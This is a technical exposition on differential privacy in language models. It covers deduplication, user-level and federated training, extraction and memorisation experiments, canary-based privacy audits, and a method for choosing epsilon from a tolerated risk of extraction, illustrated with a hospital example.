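The argument is sound, but how much it matters depends on the secret. Suppose an attacker gives Alice's divorce a prior probability of 5%. Under a pure replace-one guarantee of ε = 2, one record can raise this to at most 28%, while three records can raise it to 95%. Three records containing a random door code can raise its probability from one in a million to at most 403 in a million. Brown and colleagues allow that a password within a single record may be an exception to their criticism. The calculation extends the exception to long random secrets in a few records, but not to divorces and diagnoses, where a few mentions are enough to make the bound too weak to protect them.

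### Removing the repeats

The easiest remedy for repeated text is to delete duplicates before training. Without differential privacy, repetition greatly increases memorisation. When Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m on planted texts, the average counterfactual memorisation was 0.007 for texts that occurred once, 0.035 for those that occurred twice, 0.178 for four copies and 0.552 for eight.

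Under differential privacy, deduplication lowers $k$. If it reduced the hospital's ten texts to four, ε and δ would give a limit of 0.3%, whereas with ten they give none. Software can easily find quoted emails and copied notes, but it can miss the daughter's "493 027", and Bob's question about custody doesn't resemble Alice's message at all, so the hospital would still have to guess $k$. Brown and colleagues make the same point about the journalists, whose emails shared a secret topic but few exact phrases.

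Deduplication can also weaken the guarantee if the hospital ignores it in the accounting. Suppose the software goes through the messages in order and deletes any message that closely resembles one it has kept. Adding one message near the start could cause it to delete three later ones. The training set then differs by four messages because of one record, so the ε computed for DP-SGD alone is too low.

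### Training with users as the unit

Chua and colleagues compare two ways to protect all of a user's text. The first keeps at most $k$ records from each user and adds enough noise for group privacy to cover all $k$. The second, user-wise DP-SGD, draws a random batch of users at each training step, averages the gradients of several records from each user, clips each user's average and adds noise. Even a user with thousands of records contributes at most one clipped average to each batch.

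They fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on the Enron emails, with the sender as the unit, and measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. Without clipping or noise, the second method's data selection gave 18.6. User-wise DP-SGD gave 28.3 at ε = 8, 31.0 at ε = 3 and 33.4 at ε = 1. The first method was at most 0.2 worse at each of these settings, so the choice between the methods mattered far less than the cost of privacy itself. (Protecting single emails would have cost something too, so these figures overstate the price of moving from emails to users.)

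In the first method, more records per user bring more varied text but also require more noise. At ε = 1, five records per sender gave better predictions than two or ten. The second method has no such trade-off, since extra records from a user do not increase the noise.

In theory, user-level privacy can sacrifice less accuracy than this. Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues (2023) prove in *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* that if each user contributes $m$ examples, the number of users needed for the same accuracy falls by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{m}$. But such results usually assume that all the examples come from the same distribution, and people write about different things. Chua and colleagues tested one such algorithm, which adds less noise when users' gradients are close together. It could help only if the gradients were within about a tenth of the clipping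 threshold of each other, but in the real data the distance was about as large as the threshold.

### Text that belongs to several people

Standard user-level training assigns each email only to its sender, so a person's guarantee doesn't cover what others write to them. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) assign each email to its sender and all its recipients. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ only in the contents of emails that one person sent or received. Alice's guarantee then covers Bob's question about custody as well as her own message, but still not what Bob told Charlie.

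The definition also protects only what the emails say. Who wrote to whom is the same in both datasets, so there is no guarantee of hiding that a patient corresponded with an HIV clinic. Ganesh and colleagues chose this weaker definition because hiding the correspondence itself is much harder, and they think a realistic attack on their algorithms that exploits this gap is unlikely.

Before training, they select a set of emails in which nobody appears more than $k$ times. This is trivial when each email belongs to one person. When emails involve several people, finding the largest such set is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. A simple greedy selection was competitive with more elaborate versions in most of their tests, though it favours emails with few participants.

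A hospital would have trouble with this selection because a few staff members answer many patients. Suppose 500 staff members had written the replies in the 499,286 Vanderbilt message pairs. If no one may appear more than ten times, at most 5,000 pairs are left for training. The hospital could keep far more data by assigning each pair to the patient alone, but its staff would have weaker protection.

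### Federated learning by device

On phones, each user's text is already separate. In federated learning, many devices help train one model without sending the developer their readable text, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls user-level privacy a natural fit for this setting. The noise should be added to the combined result, because adding enough on each phone to protect its user is not currently practical.

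*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Google now uses for its Android keyboard. Phones used to compute gradients themselves when they were charging and online. Now they upload encrypted text, and special hardware decrypts it only for training programs that Google has published in advance. Because the system collects all the text before training starts, it can spread each phone's contributions evenly. Over 5,000 steps, no phone took part more than three times, compared with up to eight under the old system. The old schedule would have needed nearly twice as much noise for the same privacy guarantee.

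In a live test of an English model, the privacy budget, measured in zCDP, fell from 0.641 to 0.215 with no measurable loss in typing speed. For Gaussian noise, zCDP equals $\mu^2/2$, so μ fell from about 1.13 to 0.66. If somebody typed a random six-digit code on only one phone, however often, the lower μ limits an attacker's chance of guessing it in one try to about 21 in a million. If somebody also typed the code on a second phone, μ doubles and the limit rises to about 300 in a million.

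These models have at most ten million parameters, a hundredth of *VaultGemma*'s size. The low noise also depends on having enough participants. Training on 6,500 phones per step for 5,000 steps requires 32.5 million contributions, which for the English model came from 11.8 million uploads. A hospital copying this schedule with one upload from each of 499,286 patients would have to use every patient's text about 65 times, and would need much more noise for the same protection.

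## What tests of privately trained language models have found

Differential privacy guarantees little for text that is easy to guess or that occurs in many records. Researchers have tested what privately trained models do with such text. Some try to extract training text from a model. Others plant canaries, run membership tests on them, and use the results to calculate a lower bound on ε.

### A million passages from VaultGemma

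Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, on the same data as the ordinary model Gemma 2 27B, about 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text. VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to single sequences. The developers tested for memorisation on about a million passages sampled from across the training data. They used the usual test, which prompts the model with a 50-token prefix and checks whether it produces the 50-token suffix that followed in the training data. They counted both exact matches and approximate ones, with an edit distance of up to 10%.

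*VaultGemma* reports no matches of either kind. All the non-private Gemma models in the comparison reproduced a detectable share of their training data. That share has fallen over time, which the developers attribute to changes in architecture and training. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design, so those changes cannot explain its result.

If the passages are a random sample, finding no match in a million means the true rate is below about three in a million, at 95% confidence. The theory predicts this result for a passage that occurs in only one sequence. A model that has never seen a string of 50 unpredictable tokens almost never produces them in order, and at ε = 2, training on the sequence can raise the probability that it does by a factor of at most 7.4.

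A guarantee for single sequences allows a model to memorise text that occurs in thousands of them, as a software licence may, so the theory does not predict the absence of boilerplate. One possible reason that none turned up is that VaultGemma is a fairly weak model. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B scored 40%. Its developers consider it about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. A model that predicts text less well also recites less of it, so the test cannot show how much of the result is due to a general loss of ability.

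### Planted texts in private fine-tuning

Fine-tuning allows more controlled tests, because researchers can plant a text a known number of times and compare private with ordinary training. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m at seven values of ε between 0.05 and 16, with planted texts that occurred once, twice, four times or eight times. Each of the 28 combinations had 32 planted texts. Average counterfactual memorisation was within 0.006 of zero in every combination, and the researchers extracted none of the texts.

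For texts that occurred once, this says little about privacy, because there was hardly any memorisation to prevent. The same training without clipping or noise produced a value of only 0.007. With eight copies, ordinary training reached 0.552, and private training made a real difference. The privacy guarantee cannot explain that difference at the larger values of ε. At ε = 16 with eight copies, the cap on counterfactual memorisation is practically 1, so the guarantee did not rule out complete memorisation.

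Che and colleagues point out that a measurement near zero does not test a cap near one. They count eight settings in which a violation would have been visible, because the cap was at most 0.2 and more than three times the standard error. The cap held in all eight, but these settings work out to have an ε of 0.25 or less, far below the values that developers use for language models. In the strictest setting, with ε = 0.05 and one copy, the cap was 0.025 and the measured value was −0.006, with a standard error of 0.003.

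Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 ordinary training examples, with between one and fifty copies of each. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with clipped gradients but no noise, and DP-SGD with ε = 5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They gave each fine-tuned model the words that preceded an address or number, and counted a success if the right value appeared anywhere in the output. The table gives the smallest number of copies at which they extracted at least half of the planted values.

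| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping only | DP-SGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | never |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | never |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | never |
| VaultGemma 1B | never | never | never |

They did not extract any values from the four models trained with DP-SGD, even values with fifty copies in the training data. Differential privacy did not guarantee this result, because fifty copies turn an ε of 5 into a combined ε of 250, which is too large to limit extraction meaningfully. There were 80 values with fifty copies each, so for any one model, finding none is consistent with an extraction rate of up to 3.7% for such values, at 95% confidence.

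Clipping alone delayed extraction for two of the models but did not prevent it, so much of the protection must have come from the noise. The noise may have worked partly by keeping the models from learning much at all. All three kinds of training used the same small learning rate (the size of each step), and noisy training often needs a larger one to learn as much. Noor and colleagues report that the loss of usefulness varied from model to model.

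Even with ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma memorised less of the new text than the other models did. Its privacy guarantee cannot explain this, because it covers only the pretraining text. A plausible explanation is that a weaker model picks up new details more slowly.

### Names in court cases and hospital records

Real personal details, unlike planted ones, recur in different contexts, and other text helps to predict them. In an older experiment, described in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) did find leaks of such details under differential privacy. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, on the Enron emails and on reviews of health-care facilities, using ε = 8 for the private versions. They then generated about four million tokens from each model without a prompt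 and counted the personal details from the training data that appeared, excluding any that the public GPT-2 also produced.

The researchers recovered 23% of the personal details in the court cases from the ordinary version of GPT-2 Large, and 3% from the private version. The reduction was smaller for the emails, from 7.2% to 2.3%, and for the reviews, from 13.6% to 6.5%.

Whether a detail leaked depended on how often it was repeated and how easy it was to guess, as the theory would suggest. Details that occurred only once sometimes leaked from ordinary models but never from private ones. In tests on the Enron emails, the private models leaked no real phone numbers, but they did leak email addresses with about as many tokens. Email addresses are much easier to guess than phone numbers because they usually contain the person's name.

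In another test, the attacker saw a sentence from the court cases with a personal detail blanked out and had to choose the correct detail from 100 candidates. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against the ordinary GPT-2 Large and 8.3% against the private one. If every candidate is equally likely beforehand, κ is 1%, and ε = 8 would allow a success rate of 99.97%. So the private model leaked far less than the guarantee permits, but the attacker still did better than random guessing.

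The context alone probably doesn't explain all of the 8.3%. The same attack was right only 1% of the time on a model fine-tuned on text with the personal details masked, though that model may have been poor at predicting names in general, having seen so many masks. A membership test on the private model did no better than chance, so the model apparently revealed something about the people in the training data while revealing almost nothing about which sentences were in it.

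Lukas and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *by whom* a record was contributed from *about whom* it was written. Differential privacy hides who contributed a record, but the model can still learn a fact that several records share. Lukas and colleagues add that sensitive facts are usually not shared widely, so protecting contributors often protects the people they mention too.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, give the same explanation for leaks they found in hospital text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to draft follow-up plans, using 26,306 German discharge summaries from an orthopaedics department in Munich. Patients' names occurred in the input but not in the plans the model learned to write. The attacker then gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and, in some tests, the first letter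 of the name. The figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over several training runs.

| What the model produced | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | DP-SGD, ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right name, given its first letter | 25 | 46 | 27 |
| Any name from the data | 1,940 | 1,562 | 327 |
| Any name from the data, given a first letter | 9,638 | 9,835 | 7,013 |

Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods reduce direct memorisation by only about 40%, and that measurable leakage persists. The first column can be read less pessimistically. Before fine-tuning, the model had not been trained on the summaries, yet it produced the right name 25 times. Ordinary fine-tuning added about 21 correct names, and private fine-tuning added about two. Differential privacy therefore removed about nine tenths of what fine-tuning had added, and most of the remaining correct names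 were probably guesses.

The counts for any name in the data are even harder to interpret as leakage, because the private model scored well below the model that had seen none of the data. Szep and colleagues note that fine-tuning taught the model to write placeholders where the follow-up plans had masked names, which would lower these counts without changing what the model had memorised.

The researchers' explanation of why differential privacy may fail is right in principle, but the experiment offers little evidence that it failed here. The discharge summaries were not grouped by patient, so the researchers could not test whether a guarantee for each patient's complete text would have done better. The loss of quality from adding privacy depended heavily on the amount of data. The quality score fell only from 0.72 to 0.70 on the discharge summaries, but from 0.86 to 0.55 on a set of 2,553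 pathology reports.

One rival method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), did lower the number of correct names below the level before fine-tuning. It trains a model to prefer answers with the personal details masked. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the correct names to 3, compared with 50 for differential privacy and 83 before fine-tuning. DPO discourages the model from giving any names, including ones it could have guessed, but it offers no guarantee. When Szep and colleagues reworded their requests to the smaller DPO model, it produced almost as many names from the data as the model without fine-tuning did with the same wording.

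### How loose is the bound?

All these private models leaked much less than their guarantees allowed, but most of the guarantees allowed almost any amount of leakage. The eight strictest settings tested by Che and colleagues did put a low cap on counterfactual memorisation, and the models stayed within it. A strict limit on extraction is much harder to check. For a random six-digit code at ε = 2, the limit on the chance of extraction is 7.4 in a million. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would have to plant about 400,000 such codes and recover none.

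The gap between the bound and how much models leak also varies. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues with invented authors, some models with ε = 8 revealed most of the genres and others hardly any. The researchers kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in prediction, so failed training does not explain the low leakage. They saw the same kind of variation in GPT-2 models fine-tuned on the Enron emails, where the secrets were details such as phone numbers. It grew with ε, model size and dataset size.

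The learning rate had the largest effect on memorisation. Multiplying it by a given factor raised memorisation two to four times as much as multiplying the batch size by the same factor, and the effect of the number of training steps was in between. This limits ε as a measure of risk, because the usual accounting for DP-SGD does not include the learning rate. The accounting assumes an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, and scaling the gradients afterwards doesn't change what that attacker can learn. With a learning rate of zero, the model would never change and would reveal nothing about its training data, but its ε would be the same.

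Developers usually fix ε and then tune the other settings for the best predictions. Hu and colleagues found that following the common advice for doing so (larger batches, more steps, higher learning rates) also increases memorisation. They suggest rules for choosing between settings with the same ε. For the same total computation, larger batches with fewer steps led to less memorisation. So did lowering the learning rate and increasing computation by the same factor. Among models that predicted well enough, those chosen by these rules consistently memorised less than the model with the best predictions. The rules come from regressions on GPT-2 and Llama 2, so they may not hold for other models.

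Hu and colleagues conclude that ε cannot be used for certification. Suppose one hospital trains a model with ε = 8, tests it thoroughly and finds no leaks, so a regulator accepts any model with an ε of 8 or less. A second hospital could then train a model with ε = 4 and a much higher learning rate, and that model might leak more than the first.

This objection applies to certifying a *measured* leakage rate. A proven limit does carry over, because anything that follows from ε = 8 and a given baseline holds for every model with an ε of 8 or less, regardless of the learning rate. In the experiment with the invented authors, however, the limit at ε = 8 was too weak to rule out either the best or the worst results, because the genres were guessable and each profile occurred in several paraphrases.

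So ε sets an upper limit on the risk but does not measure it. For the same text and kind of record, a lower ε lowers that limit, but the model with the lower ε has not necessarily memorised less.

### Estimating epsilon from an attack

An audit starts from a membership attack on models whose training data the tester controls. If training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the attack's detection rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. Solving this for ε, and doing the same with the two datasets exchanged, gives

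$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{miss rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}},\;\; \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{miss rate}}\right\}.$$

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, work through an example with 200 trained models, half with the target record and half without. The attack misses 35 of the 100 models trained with the record and wrongly flags 25 of the 100 trained without it. The estimate of ε is the larger of log(0.65/0.25) ≈ 0.96 and log(0.75/0.35) ≈ 0.76.

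With so few models, that estimate could be far off by chance. The usual method computes a confidence interval for each of the two error rates, then finds the smallest and largest ε consistent with error rates in those intervals. In the example, this gives a range from 0.30 to 1.49, with 90% confidence. The range is wider than necessary because the two error rates are unlikely to both lie at the ends of their intervals.

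Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead. They start with a vague prior over each error rate and update it with the observed counts. For each value of ε, they add up the posterior probability of all pairs of error rates that this ε permits. This gives a probability distribution for ε, and in the example 90% of it lies between 0.52 and 1.27. In a simulated attack that was right 60% of the time, estimating ε to within 0.15 took just over 500 models, compared with about 1,500 for an older method.

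The upper end of the range, 1.27, is a limit on how well this attack distinguishes the two datasets, after allowing for luck. A better attack on the same models could give a higher figure, so only the lower end is evidence about the ε of the training procedure.

The number of trials also limits how large an ε an audit can establish. If an attack were right in all of 2,000 trials, the method with separate intervals would give a lower limit on ε between 5.6 and 6.25, depending on the type of interval. Such an audit could not show that ε is at least 8, even if the true value were infinite.

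### Canaries for language models

Training hundreds of copies of a large language model for an audit is impractical. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had reduced the number of models needed by up to a factor of 100 by testing many records on each. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used a method that Steinke and colleagues had published in 2023, which needs only one training run per audit. The tester creates 1,000 canaries, adds a random half of them to the training data, and later guesses, for some of them, whether each was included.

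Before seeing the model, the tester gives each canary even odds of having been included. Leaving δ aside, the bound on posterior odds then limits the probability that a guess is right to $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4. If the tester is right more often than a given ε allows, and luck is an unlikely explanation, the true ε must be larger.

Panda and colleagues audited models with a claimed ε of 4, making 100 guesses per audit. Even if every guess had been right, they could not have shown with 99% confidence that ε was as high as 4. The highest lower bound they could have reported was about 3.05, or 2.99 after allowing for δ, because a smaller ε would produce 100 correct guesses at most 1% of the time.

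Each of their canaries was a string of random tokens followed by a one-token secret, and they varied how they chose the secret. The next table shows average estimates for GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on two datasets with two methods, always with a claimed ε of 4.

| Choice of secret token | Lower limit on ε, 95% confidence | Lower limit on ε, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A new token that occurs nowhere else | 0.97 | 0.77 |
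| A token that rarely follows the one before | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| A token that is rare in the dataset | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| A token that the original model finds unlikely | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| A random token | 0.09 | 0 |

The training procedure and its guarantee were the same in every row, but the estimate varied tenfold depending on the canary. A developer who had used only random tokens, as earlier audits did, might have thought that the model leaked almost nothing. Random secrets do have an advantage in extraction tests, because nobody can guess them beforehand. The highest estimate for any model was 1.29, for GPT-2 XL, equivalent to about 86 correct guesses out of 100.

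The estimate also depended on other details of the training. In the main experiments, each canary appeared about 100 times during training. When each appeared about once, with the noise adjusted to keep ε at 4, the estimate was zero. It was also zero when the model was trained to predict the whole text, as in pretraining, instead of only the secret token. An audit of this kind would therefore probably give an estimate of zero for a model like VaultGemma, whatever its true ε.

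### Newer audits, and audits that exceed the claimed epsilon

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) uses canaries written by a language model. The researchers prompted Gemma 3 12B for texts in the style of the private data and sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more frequent. The resulting canaries are unusual enough to stand out but coherent enough for the model under test to learn. On models fine-tuned on the Enron emails, they gave stronger attacks than earlier types of canary. Because these canaries contain nobody's data, a tester can also repeat them to see how protection weakens when a small group shares a secret.

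They report leakage as μ, the parameter of the Gaussian trade-off curve, instead of ε. For a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $a$, the estimate is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(d) - \Phi^{-1}(a).$$

Suppose an attack detects 10% of canaries with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The formula for ε gives log 10, or 2.3. The formula for μ gives 1.04, and a Gaussian mechanism with that μ has an ε of about 4.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The second estimate is twice as high because it assumes that the rest of the trade-off curve is Gaussian, which a single pair of error rates cannot confirm. The assumption is reasonable for most DP-SGD training, but an estimate that relies on it is not a strict lower limit.

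Mitchell and colleagues also audit artificial text written by a fine-tuned model, which a hospital might release instead of the model. They fine-tune a second model on this text and check whether it assigns higher probability to canaries the first model was trained on than to other canaries. This detects traces spread thinly over the collection, even when no canary appears word for word. Their main results show that audits have improved, but they concern models trained without differential privacy, so they do not measure how far the leakage from private language models falls below the claimed ε.

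Outside language models, audit estimates have come much closer to the claimed ε, and some have exceeded it. *Beyond Membership* (2025) tested classifiers trained on images and on shopping records. The testers designed a canary's gradients directly instead of planting unusual examples, so that each gradient had nearly the maximum length that clipping allows and all pointed the same way. Their estimates were higher than the accounting's ε for add/remove neighbours.

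The accounting could still be correct, because the canaries tested whether an attacker could tell a record from its replacement, and replacing a record can change the log odds by up to twice the add/remove ε. An audit can therefore contradict a claimed ε only if both use the same definition of neighbouring datasets. Definitions vary. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues define neighbours by replacement, whereas VaultGemma's accounting compares the data with a version in which one sequence contributes nothing.

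The result also suggests why estimates for language models are so low. The accounting has to cover an attacker who controls gradients and watches every training step, and it can be close to exact for such an attacker. Panda and colleagues could only plant text and query the finished model. Part of the gap between 1.29 and 4 is therefore due to the weaker attack, but an audit cannot show how large that part is.

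### Why a clean result is no upper limit

A proof of differential privacy limits how well any possible attack can succeed, while an audit tries only one or a few attacks. If an attack succeeds too often, the claimed ε is wrong, and testers have found programming errors this way. If the attack fails, a better canary or a better test might still succeed, as the differences between Panda and colleagues' canaries show.

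Rare leaks are particularly hard to detect. Suppose a fault in the hospital's software causes one training run in 1,000 to produce a model that recites a patient's message. An audit of 200 runs would miss the fault 82% of the time, and an audit of a single run would almost always miss it. No feasible number of runs could check a claimed δ of 10⁻¹⁰.

A low estimate of ε is also weak evidence about extraction. Hu and colleagues audited their own models with Panda and colleagues' method and compared the estimated ε with how much each model had memorised. The rank correlation was −0.13, so the estimates were practically useless for identifying the models that had memorised the most. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the audit was too weak to detect the real differences or whether membership and memorisation differ too much for one to predict the other. In either case, a hospital that wants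 to know whether its model reproduces door codes has to test for that directly, and a clean result applies only to the prompts it tried.

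## Choosing epsilon from a tolerated risk of extraction

The hospital has to set the noise level before training, when it has no model to test. It could copy an ε from another project and work out later what that value guarantees, or it could choose the highest chance of extraction it would accept and solve the extraction bound for ε.

### The procedure

If $k$ records contain a secret, an add/remove guarantee of ε limits an attacker's chance of guessing it to $e^{k\varepsilon}\kappa$. Keeping this at or below a tolerated risk τ requires

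$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{\tau}{\kappa}.$$

To use the formula, the hospital goes through six steps.

1. Name the secret and the attacker, including what the attacker already knows.
2. Set the number of guesses and the tolerated risk τ.
3. Find an upper limit on the baseline κ for that many guesses.
4. Choose the privacy unit and count the records that contain the secret.
5. Solve for ε, or for the noise level if the full trade-off curve is available.
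6. Check that δ adds little to the risk.

Suppose the patient's key safe never locks out someone who enters wrong codes, and an attacker who knows the wording of the message has time to try 100 codes. If all six-digit codes are equally likely, κ is 100 in a million, or 0.01%. The hospital tolerates a risk of 1%, which is 100 times κ. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so if a single record contains the code, ε can be as high as 4.6.

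But the patient, the daughter and a nurse have all written the code down. If a record is all the text by one author, the code is in three records, so $k$ is 3 and the limit falls to about 1.5. If a record is one token sequence, the code is in ten records and the limit is 0.46.

The baseline matters just as much. If an attacker knows that the codes all begin with 49, 100 guesses will succeed 1% of the time without any model. That already equals the tolerated risk, so the formula gives ε = 0.

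The last step is to choose δ. For three records and ε = 1.5, group privacy multiplies δ by about 27. The added risk to this patient is negligible at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and only 0.03 percentage points at δ = 10⁻⁵. However, 10⁻⁵ is about five times 1/499,286, where 499,286 is the number of records, so the hospital should choose the smaller value.

A tolerated risk of 1% may also be too generous. If half a million patients had such codes, it would allow about 5,000 correct guesses, compared with 50 without a model. A regulator concerned with all of these patients might permit only a doubling of the baseline, to 0.02%. For a code that appears in one record, the limit on ε would then be ln 2, or 0.69.

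### Why one epsilon does not suit every secret

The patient's messages also mention a diagnosis. Suppose an attacker who knows the patient's age and clinic would give the most likely diagnosis a probability of 5%, and the hospital wants to keep the chance of a correct guess to 10% or less. The limit is again double the starting probability, so ε can be at most 0.69, or 0.23 if the diagnosis is in three records.

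The formula depends only on the ratio of τ to κ. Each random digit added to a secret divides κ by ten and raises the permitted ε by 2.3. A 20-digit access key, with the same 100 guesses and the same 1% risk, would be safe at ε = 36.8. A diagnosis can't be adjusted this way, because its baseline is already half the tolerated risk. At ε = 4.6, which is enough to protect a door code in one record, an attacker could name the diagnosis correctly up to 99% of the time without violating the guarantee.

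The hospital trains one model with one ε, so the most guessable secret on its list determines ε. The hospital can accept that value, tolerate a higher risk for diagnoses, or remove the diagnoses that software can find from the text before training.

### Setting the noise from the risk

An ε from the formula has to be safe for every procedure with that guarantee, including ones that leak far more than Gaussian noise does. If the hospital knows its trade-off curve, it can skip ε and solve for the noise. For a Gaussian curve, the condition is

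$$\mu \le \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\tau)-\Phi^{-1}(\kappa)}{k}.$$

The last column of the table gives the ε that a Gaussian mechanism with this μ would report.

| Secret | Records | Largest ε from the formula | Largest μ | Reported ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door code, 100 guesses, τ = 1% | 1 | 4.6 | 1.39 | 9.5 |
| Door code, 100 guesses, τ = 1% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| Diagnosis, one guess, τ = 10% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 2.2 |
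| Diagnosis, one guess, τ = 10% | 3 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

A Gaussian mechanism with a reported ε of 9.5 is safe enough for the code in one record. Lowering the reported ε to 4.6 would require nearly twice as much noise, even though the tolerated risk is the same.

The curve also helps with repeated releases. If the hospital retrains on the same messages every quarter, the basic composition rule divides the permitted ε by four. With Gaussian noise, four independent releases reveal as much as one release with half the noise, so the hospital only has to halve μ for each release.

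Kulynych and colleagues tested how much this kind of calibration can gain. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of short texts and limited the increase in an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record to 15 percentage points, whatever the baseline chance. Calculating the risk from the trade-off curve let them use about 20% less noise than the older Rényi bound of Balle and colleagues required, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%. The experiment compares two ways of calculating the same risk, so it does not measure the gain over choosing a conventional ε. The task has only two classes, so 52% is hardly better than guessing, and a model that already worked well would probably gain less from the same reduction in noise.

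A limit that holds for every baseline is also stricter than most secrets require. For Gaussian noise, a limit of 15 percentage points corresponds to μ = 0.38, while μ = 1.39 is enough to protect the door code in one record. But with such a limit, nobody has to estimate κ. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a developer could make a release look safe by assuming too low a baseline, and they want developers to justify the baseline openly.

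### Limiting the risk or the change in risk

The tolerated risk τ limits the attacker's final chance of success, however much of that chance comes from the model. Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, describe a method that can also limit how much the release changes that chance. The organisation releasing the data writes a risk profile, which states the highest posterior probability it will accept for each prior probability. It then calculates the largest ε that satisfies the profile at each prior, and uses the smallest of these values. The calculation doesn't use the confidential data, so it causes no privacy loss.

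Their attacker may be unsure whether the person is in the data at all. Let $p$ be the attacker's prior probability that the person is included, and $q$ the probability that an included person has the sensitive value. There are three possibilities: the person is included with that value, included with another value, or absent. Under an add/remove guarantee, the release can favour the first over absence by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and over another value by at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that the person is included with the sensitive value is at most

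$$\frac{pq}{pq + e^{-2\varepsilon}\,p(1-q) + e^{-\varepsilon}(1-p)}.$$

This requires pure differential privacy and an attacker who considers the person's record independent of the others.

In one example, a health-care provider publishes counts of people with a certain cancer, so being in the data reveals the diagnosis and $q$ is 1. Under the profile, an attacker's belief may rise to 10% or to three times the prior, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a prior of 3.3%, where the permitted ε is lowest, at 1.17. Above a prior of one third, tripling would exceed 100%, so the profile sets no limit, but with ε at 1.17 a prior of 40% can still rise to at most 68%.

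The method can require a smaller ε than the extraction formula. If an attacker knows that the patient's messages are in the data and gives a particular diagnosis a probability of 5%, keeping the posterior at or below 10% requires an ε of at most 0.37, compared with 0.69 from the formula. The smaller value limits the attacker's confidence after every possible release, whereas the formula limits the chance of a correct guess averaged over releases.

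Researchers disagree about whether to limit the posterior risk or its increase over the prior. Sørensen and colleagues follow McClure and Reiter's earlier argument that the posterior alone is not enough, because it includes what the attacker already believed. An absolute limit is also impractical when the prior is high. If the attacker already gives the diagnosis a probability of 10%, a limit of 10% permits only ε = 0, so the hospital could release nothing useful, even though it did not cause the suspicion.

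Kazan and Reiter point out that a fixed limit on the ratio has the opposite problem, because it is needlessly strict when the prior is tiny. If the same ratio $r$ applies to every prior, ε can be at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln r$, which is only 0.55 when $r = 3$. A third option is to cap the difference between posterior and prior. Under a replace-one guarantee, a cap of ten percentage points at every prior allows ε = 0.40.

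For the door code, an absolute limit seems right, because the patient's safety depends on how likely a stranger is to have the code, and almost all of that risk would come from the model. For a diagnosis that many people could guess, the hospital is responsible only for what its model adds. A profile that combines the two limits covers both cases. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) proposes a related method, in which the organisation limits the attacker's posterior odds and converts those limits to ε.

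None of these methods can determine how much risk is acceptable, and the need for accuracy can lead an agency to accept more. Kazan and Reiter imagine an agency in Durham County, North Carolina, that publishes a noisy count of infant deaths. The agency wants less than a 10% chance that the noise puts the county on the wrong side of a national target of 6 deaths per 1,000 births. If the true rate is 0.25 away from the target, a difference of about one death among 4,012 births, only the most permissive risk profile they consider is accurate enough. It allows an attacker's belief to rise to 50% or to five times the prior, and gives ε = 2.2. An agency that keeps loosening its profile until the figures are accurate enough has in effect chosen ε for accuracy. To prevent this, the hospital could fix τ before it sees how well the model performs.

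### What stronger privacy costs

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how noise affects training from scratch. They trained BERT models, which fill in masked words, at 18 noise levels and sizes of up to 778 million parameters. They used the results to predict the best model for a given ε, number of contributors and amount of computation.

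Privacy makes the best model for a given amount of computation much smaller. With 10²² arithmetic operations, it has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion in ordinary training. Additional computation also eventually stops helping, and with 100 million contributors and ε = 1, there is little to gain beyond about 10²⁰ operations. Raising ε alone has diminishing returns too. It works best when batches also get larger. At ε = 1,000, as at ε = 1, the best models needed far more training tokens per parameter than the 20 usual in ordinary training.

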